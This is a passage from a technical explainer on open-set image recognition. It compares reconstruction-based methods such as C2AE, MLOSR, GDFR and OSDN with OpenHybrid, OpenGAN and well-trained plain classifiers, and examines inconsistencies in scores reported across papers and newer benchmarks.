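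Perera also tested the choice to threshold activations instead of softmax probabilities. The test was the same kind of CIFAR10 test that Oza and Patel had used for MLOSR, with a 13-layer network and unknown images from ImageNet and LSUN. When the unknown images were shrunk, activations gave an F-measure about 0.02 higher. When they were cropped, softmax probabilities did better by 0.06 on ImageNet and 0.09 on LSUN. Perera suggests that a crop contains little structure, so the network spreads its probability over several classes. Vaze and colleagues favour the maximum activation, but Perera's results show that the better score can depend on the unknown images, which nobody has when choosing a score.

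### Other uses of self-supervision

Not all uses of transformations in open-set recognition fit Perera's explanation. GDFR trains its features to record how an image has been rotated, whereas Jia and Chan (2021) trained their Detransformation Autoencoder to produce features that stay the same however the image is transformed. They found that pre-training a network this way significantly improved open-set recognition, so sensitivity to orientation can't be the only thing that helps. Perhaps any additional task helps if it makes a network attend to the content of an image.

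Sun and Dong describe another approach, in which Esmaeilpour and colleagues rotated images of known classes and used them as stand-ins for unknown images. This gives the classifier examples to reject during training, which GDFR's classifier does not have.

GDFR also discards its transformation branch before testing, although the branch might help to detect unknown images. A network that has learned to recognise a rotated horse may be less sure whether an unfamiliar object is the right way up. *Test Time Transform Prediction for Open Set Histopathological Image Recognition* (2022) applies this idea to microscope images of tissue. Its network classifies each image and predicts whether it has been transformed, and the method uses the network's confidence in the second prediction to decide whether to reject the image.

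### OSDN and adversarial images

Patel's group next combined reconstruction and self-supervision to defend against adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for a person to notice but in a way that makes a network misclassify them. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, Shao, Perera, Yuen and Patel showed that these changes also disrupt the rejection of unknown images. They trained a network on six CIFAR10 classes and attacked the known and unknown test images. Closed-set accuracy fell from 96.0% to 31.8%, and AUROC from 0.812 to 0.515, close to guessing.

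Like MLOSR, their Open-Set Defense Network (OSDN) has a classifier and a decoder on one shared encoder. It adds a third branch that predicts which of four rotations was applied to an image. The encoder also contains denoising layers, which replace each value in its feature maps with a weighted average of values from other positions. Training keeps generating new adversarial images against the current network. The classifier learns to label them correctly, the decoder learns to reconstruct the clean originals, and the third branch learns to identify the rotation of attacked images. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three losses.

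At test time, OSDN applies OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method, to the classifier and doesn't use the decoder or the rotation branch. OpenMax measures how far an image's features lie from the average for each known class. The farther they lie, the more of that class's activation it moves to an extra "unknown" class. Reconstruction in OSDN therefore only improves the encoder, whereas C2AE and MLOSR base their decisions on it and GDFR feeds it to the classifier.

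Shao and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on CIFAR10. All but the first row of this table are for attacked images.

| Version | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean images | 92.7% | 0.837 |
| No defence | 8.6% | 0.459 |
| Adversarial training alone | 69.9% | 0.661 |
| + denoising layers | 70.4% | 0.685 |
| + decoder | 68.8% | 0.673 |
| + decoder and denoising layers | 70.6% | 0.682 |
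| + decoder and self-supervision | 71.9% | 0.685 |
| + all three (OSDN) | 72.8% | 0.696 |

Most of the protection comes from adversarial training, the standard defence of training on attacked images. It recovers 0.202 of AUROC, and the other three parts together add 0.035. The decoder contributes least, and it lowers AUROC slightly, from 0.685 to 0.682, in a network that already has denoising layers. Self-supervision adds 0.012 to 0.014 to networks that already have a decoder. Gains of this size could be partly luck, since OSDN's CIFAR10 scores in the main experiment had a spread of 0.017 across three splits under the stronger of two attacks.

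OSDN beat the other defences on every dataset, but even at its best it made many errors. Under the stronger attack, its average AUROC was 0.716 on SVHN, 0.706 on CIFAR10 and 0.582 on TinyImageNet. Shao and colleagues give no results for OSDN on clean images, so it is unclear how much the defence reduces performance in ordinary use.

The attacks on unknown images may also have been too easy to resist. An unknown image has no correct label, so Shao and colleagues attacked the class the network predicted. This tends to lower that class's score, whereas an attacker who wants an unknown image accepted would try to raise a score.

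Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, studied defences that add a "none of the above" class to a classifier. They adapted existing attacks to account for the extra class and found that the class alone isn't a sufficient defence. OSDN has such a class through OpenMax but relies mainly on adversarial training, so the finding doesn't show that OSDN would fail. It is still a reason to test OSDN against attacks that account for OpenMax.

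Shao's team later extended OSDN with a second classifier for clean images. According to Sun and Dong, the two classifiers learn from each other, which is meant to help the encoder remove adversarial noise.

### Voting over transformed images

In 2021, Perera and Patel used geometric transformations again, this time in an ensemble, a system that combines several predictions. They had found that extreme transformations can give an image quite different features. According to Sun and Dong, the ensemble passes the transformed images' features through parallel network branches and takes a majority vote. Unlike GDFR, which uses transformations only in training, the ensemble also uses them to reach its decision. Presumably the branches agree more often on a known image than on an unknown one.

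Sun and Dong report closed-set accuracies of 97.7% on SVHN, 94.3% on CIFAR10 and 65.6% on TinyImageNet for the ensemble. GDFR with WideResNet is about level on the first two but almost ten points lower on TinyImageNet. These figures cover only known images, so they don't show whether voting is better at rejecting unknown ones.

Researchers have also applied open-set methods to automatic target recognition, which identifies objects such as vehicles in radar or thermal images. Patel had worked on that problem with Nasser Nasrabadi and Rama Chellappa by 2010, and *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) cites their work and that of Vaze and colleagues.

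## How do these methods compare with other open-set recognition work?

C2AE separates known from unknown photographs better than the later methods from Patel's group, according to published scores. Several methods from other groups and a carefully trained ordinary classifier score higher than C2AE. The ranking is less certain than it looks because researchers often copy scores for competing methods from earlier papers, and some of the copied scores conflict.

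### Other ways to reject an unknown image

OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult, adjusts the scores of a trained classifier and needs no decoder or extra images. It relies on extreme value theory, as MLOSR's cut-off does. Sun and Dong report that many later researchers dropped such scores because of the computation they required and went back to simple thresholds.

OSRCI instead generates images to stand in for the unknown classes missing from the training data. Neal and colleagues start from a real image of a known class and generate a similar one that the classifier no longer assigns to that class. They then train a new classifier with the generated images as an additional class. C2AE's wrong class conditions also imitate unknown inputs using only known images.

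CROSR is closer to MLOSR, because it trains one network to classify and reconstruct. It compresses the output of several layers into short lists of numbers, which help the decoder rebuild the image, and appends these numbers to the class scores. To decide whether to reject an image, it measures how far the combined list lies from each class's average, as OpenMax does, rather than using the reconstruction error. The extra numbers can hold details that the class scores leave out.

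The compressed features seem to matter more than the reconstruction training. Oza and Patel reproduce CROSR's F-measures for CIFAR10 with unknown images from other datasets. OpenMax averaged 0.667 on an ordinary network and 0.663 on one also trained to reconstruct its input. Adding the compressed features raised the average to 0.731.

OpenHybrid has MLOSR's shared encoder and classifier but replaces the decoder with a density estimator, which measures how common an image's features are among the known data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, used a flow, a reversible network that maps the encoder's 512 features to a simple bell-shaped distribution. For features *z* and a flow *D*, the density *p*(*z*) follows from

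log *p*(*z*) = log *p*(*D*(*z*)) + log |det ∂*D*/∂*z*|.

The first term on the right is the log height of the bell where the features land. The second corrects for how much the flow stretches the space around them. For example, if there is a single feature, it lands where the bell's height is 0.4, and the flow stretches distances there by a factor of 2, then the density is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. OpenHybrid rejects an image when its log density falls below a threshold based on the lowest log density in the training set.

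Flows have a weakness similar to that of autoencoders. When trained directly on CIFAR10 photographs, they can give SVHN house numbers a higher density than the photographs. OpenHybrid, whose flow uses an encoder's features instead of raw images, reached an AUROC of 0.998 on this test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these features fit a single bell-shaped distribution better than raw images do, but they couldn't prove it. Freezing the encoder instead of training it with the flow lowered the F-measure on CIFAR10 from 0.865 to 0.791. C2AE also freezes its encoder, which may make unknown images harder to detect, although freezing could affect a decoder differently from a flow.

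Surveys don't group these methods strictly by how they reject images. Sun and Dong put C2AE, CROSR and GDFR under "reconstruction-based" methods but MLOSR under "others", as an example of multi-task learning. Judged by its rejection rule, MLOSR fits the reconstruction-based group better than GDFR, which thresholds class activations. OpenMax falls under score-based methods, and OSRCI and OpenHybrid fall under generative models.

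### The scores side by side

The table below adds some later methods. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) trains a network to tell images of known classes from generated data and real outlier images, which belong to none of those classes. OpenGAN works on features from an existing network instead of pixels. Class-inclusion (2022) also trains on outlier images and pushes them away from the region of every known class. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (CSSR, by Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives each class its own autoencoder. MoEP-AE (2022) combines an autoencoder with a flexible model of how each class's features are distributed. IT-OSR-TransP (2023) learns from the test images without their labels.

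| Method | CIFAR10 AUROC | TinyImageNet AUROC | Backbone | Extra images used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2AE | 0.895 | 0.748 | Plain convolutional | None |
| MLOSR | 0.845 | 0.718 | Plain convolutional | None |
| GDFR | 0.831 | 0.647 | WideResNet | None |
| 2021 ensemble | 0.821 | 0.709 | Plain convolutional | None |
| OpenHybrid | 0.950 | 0.793 | Plain convolutional | None |
| OpenGAN | 0.973 | 0.907 | ResNet | Real outliers |
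| Well-trained plain classifier | 0.910 | 0.826 | Plain convolutional | None |
| Class-inclusion | 0.948 | 0.785 | WideResNet | Real outliers |
| CSSR | 0.913 | 0.823 | ResNet or WideResNet | None |
| MoEP-AE | 0.962 | 0.952 | Transformer | None |
| IT-OSR-TransP | 0.965 | 0.943 | Transformer | Unlabelled test images |

MLOSR's scores come from its own paper, and the rest come from Sun and Dong's survey. Two backbones differ from the ones in the survey. The survey lists GDFR with a plain network, but 0.831 and 0.647 are its WideResNet scores. It also lists the plain classifier as a ResNet, but Vaze and colleagues used a light network similar to the one in Neal and colleagues' tests.

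Plain networks aren't always small. According to *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020), a 40-layer WideResNet has about 9 million parameters, though that is still fewer than C2AE's network.

The comparison between MLOSR and OpenHybrid is one of the fairer ones because both used networks similar to those of Neal and colleagues. OpenHybrid scores 0.105 higher on CIFAR10 and 0.075 higher on TinyImageNet, which favours density over pixel error, though their training differed in other ways. Class-inclusion uses outlier images but scores below the plain classifier on TinyImageNet, so outlier images don't guarantee a high score.

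### Why scores from different papers don't line up

In 2020, Perera and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results for GDFR on three datasets. But C2AE's 2019 scores are higher than GDFR's on CIFAR10, TinyImageNet and both CIFAR+ splits. GDFR scores higher only on SVHN, by 0.955 to 0.922. C2AE's higher scores could be consistent with the state-of-the-art claim if Perera and colleagues re-ran C2AE and got lower scores, or if they left it out of their comparison. It is unclear which happened.

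Zhang and colleagues and *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* both list C2AE at 0.895 and 0.748. *Open Set Recognition using Vision Transformer with an Additional Detection Head* (2022) took the same scores from earlier papers, and Sun and Dong also gathered their scores from other publications. These tables appear to repeat one set of experiments by Oza and Patel, so they don't independently confirm the scores.

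*C2AE* also reports a surprisingly small standard deviation for its method on CIFAR10, 0.008 compared with 0.032 for the softmax threshold and 0.029 for OSRCI. Results would normally vary more because some choices of known classes are harder than others. C2AE may be less sensitive to the choice of classes, or its five trials may have varied less than those of the other methods.

The larger spread is a reason to ignore small gaps between papers. If one trial has a standard deviation of 0.032, the average of five trials has a standard error of about 0.014, so two papers that draw different classes could easily differ by 0.02 by chance.

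CROSR's scores differ for another reason. Oza and Patel cite the CROSR paper for scores of 0.998 on MNIST, 0.955 on SVHN and 0.670 on TinyImageNet. The published paper and Sun and Dong's survey both give 0.991, 0.899 and 0.589. A single typing error can't explain three different scores. Oza and Patel may have used an earlier version of the paper, but this isn't confirmed.

MLOSR does better in comparisons that use the published scores. Its lead on TinyImageNet grows from 0.048 to 0.129, and on SVHN it goes from 0.034 behind CROSR to 0.022 ahead.

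Zhang and colleagues list CROSR at 0.883 on CIFAR10, but CROSR's own paper has no result for that split. They may have run CROSR themselves, though they say so only for the flow-based methods in their comparison.

The clearest error is in the F-measures that Sun and Dong's survey gives for C2AE. For a CIFAR10 model tested with unknown images from ImageNet and LSUN, it lists 0.837, 0.826, 0.783 and 0.801. Oza and Patel report exactly these four scores for MLOSR with VGGNet, and the only F-measure experiment in *C2AE* uses photographs of faces. The scores almost certainly belong to MLOSR, which is missing from the survey's tables. The two methods are easy to mix up because Oza and Patel published both in the same year.

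With the scores correctly attributed, MLOSR beats GDFR on three of these four tests and is almost level on the fourth, at 0.801 to 0.805. It also beats OpenHybrid on three of the four, despite its much lower AUROC on the standard splits. This may be partly because the F-measure depends on labeling known images correctly as well as on rejecting unknown ones. *OpenGAN* reports an extreme example with 200 known classes, in which a classifier that rejected nothing still scored 0.553.

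### Is a good classifier enough?

Vaze and colleagues questioned whether special open-set methods are needed. They kept the ordinary classifier and improved its training with 600 passes through the data, stronger image augmentation, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 1. They also applied the threshold to the highest activation instead of the softmax probability. This is the plain classifier in the table, which scored 0.910 on CIFAR10 and 0.826 on TinyImageNet.

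The softmax baseline that Oza and Patel copied from Neal and colleagues for both 2019 papers had much room for improvement. C2AE beats that baseline by 0.218 on CIFAR10, while better training and a different score gained 0.233 without a decoder.

C2AE, MLOSR and GDFR might also improve with the same training, so this doesn't prove that reconstruction is useless. Vaze and colleagues applied the training to two earlier methods, including ARPL, the strongest at the time. ARPL learns points that represent "everything except this class" and scores an image by its distance from them. It improved too, but ended up almost level with the plain classifier. Nobody appears to have tested the methods from Patel's group this way, and GDFR's ablation is still evidence in favour of reconstruction.

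Vaze and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.95) between closed-set accuracy and AUROC across three methods and the standard datasets. Much of this correlation could reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets, as MNIST is easy on both measures and TinyImageNet is hard on both.

Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by testing many networks on the same data. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99.

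Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.7, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable warning. However, calibration is defined on images from the known classes, so it doesn't guarantee low confidence on images from other classes. This is the old objection that a classifier's uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate an unknown class.

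Sun and Dong agree with the general trend but note many exceptions when they compare methods in pairs. Their tables include these:

| Dataset | Method | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | C2AE | 43.0% | 0.748 |
| TinyImageNet | GDFR | 55.9% | 0.647 |
| TinyImageNet | OpenGAN | 68.4% | 0.907 |
| TinyImageNet | Well-trained plain classifier | 86.2% | 0.826 |
| CIFAR10 | OpenHybrid | 92.6% | 0.950 |
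| CIFAR10 | 2021 ensemble | 94.3% | 0.821 |

In each pair, the more accurate method is worse at detecting unknown images. Sun and Dong attribute this to unknown images that closely resemble known ones, because pushing those images away can also damage the boundaries between known classes. OpenGAN learned from outlier images, so its pair is weaker evidence. The CIFAR10 pair doesn't have this problem, but it still compares scores from different papers.

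Accuracy is therefore a good guide when comparing similar networks, but it can't replace a direct test of rejection. Some researchers now report the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which measures both accuracy and rejection. It tracks the share of known images that a system accepts and labels correctly as the share of unknown images it wrongly accepts increases. A method with C2AE's accuracy on TinyImageNet would score badly on OSCR no matter how well it rejected unknown images.

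### Pretrained models and harder tests

The old splits no longer separate the best methods well. Sun and Dong wrote that by 2023 recent methods scored close to the maximum on them, especially methods using transformers, which are networks that relate every part of an image to every other part. They called for larger, harder datasets with higher-resolution images.

Vaze and colleagues had already proposed such a test, the Semantic Shift Benchmark. It includes tests on bird species, car models and aircraft types, and a large one on ImageNet, and it grades many of the unknown classes by how much they resemble the known ones. On the birds, the plain classifier's AUROC falls from 0.883 for the easy unknown species to 0.793 for the others. MoEP-AE's AUROC, which is 0.952 on TinyImageNet, falls from 0.957 to 0.852.

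Pretraining raises a different problem, because a network may already have been trained on classes that a test treats as unknown. In the ImageNet experiment, a vision transformer rejected unknown images better than its accuracy would predict, but Vaze and colleagues point out that its pretraining data had included categories from the "unknown" set. High scores for pretrained networks may therefore partly reflect this earlier training.

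Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, make the boundary even less clear. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes a shift towards pretraining on collections of up to 5 billion such pairs and testing on open-ended benchmarks. A model trained this way can often recognise a category from its name, without a labelled training set for the task. *LMC* (2023) combines several large models to recognise known classes and reject unknown ones without further training. Its tests still use the CIFAR and TinyImageNet splits, where it is hard to be sure that any class is new to such models.

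Scaling up models hasn't removed the problem. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 30,752 images of 560 concepts in seven categories. All 37 did worse on a harder subset of 14,285 images. Newer models weren't always better, and a higher overall score didn't mean improvement in every category. The benchmark measures whether a model recognises an unusual concept, not whether it rejects one, so its results aren't directly comparable with C2AE's.

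Researchers continued to use reconstruction after Patel's group published its methods, but some reconstructed network features instead of pixels. CSSR uses one autoencoder per class to reconstruct a network's internal feature maps and compares the errors, much as C2AE compares reconstructions under each class condition. In Sun and Dong's comparison on CIFAR10 with unknown images from other datasets, CSSR's F-measures of 0.909 to 0.941 are second only to those of IT-OSR-TransP.

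*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) still included C2AE and GDFR among its baselines, and in 2026 Yamaç and colleagues were working on ways to make autoencoders reject unfamiliar images. It is unclear whether any of the leading open-set methods of 2025 and 2026 rely on reconstruction.
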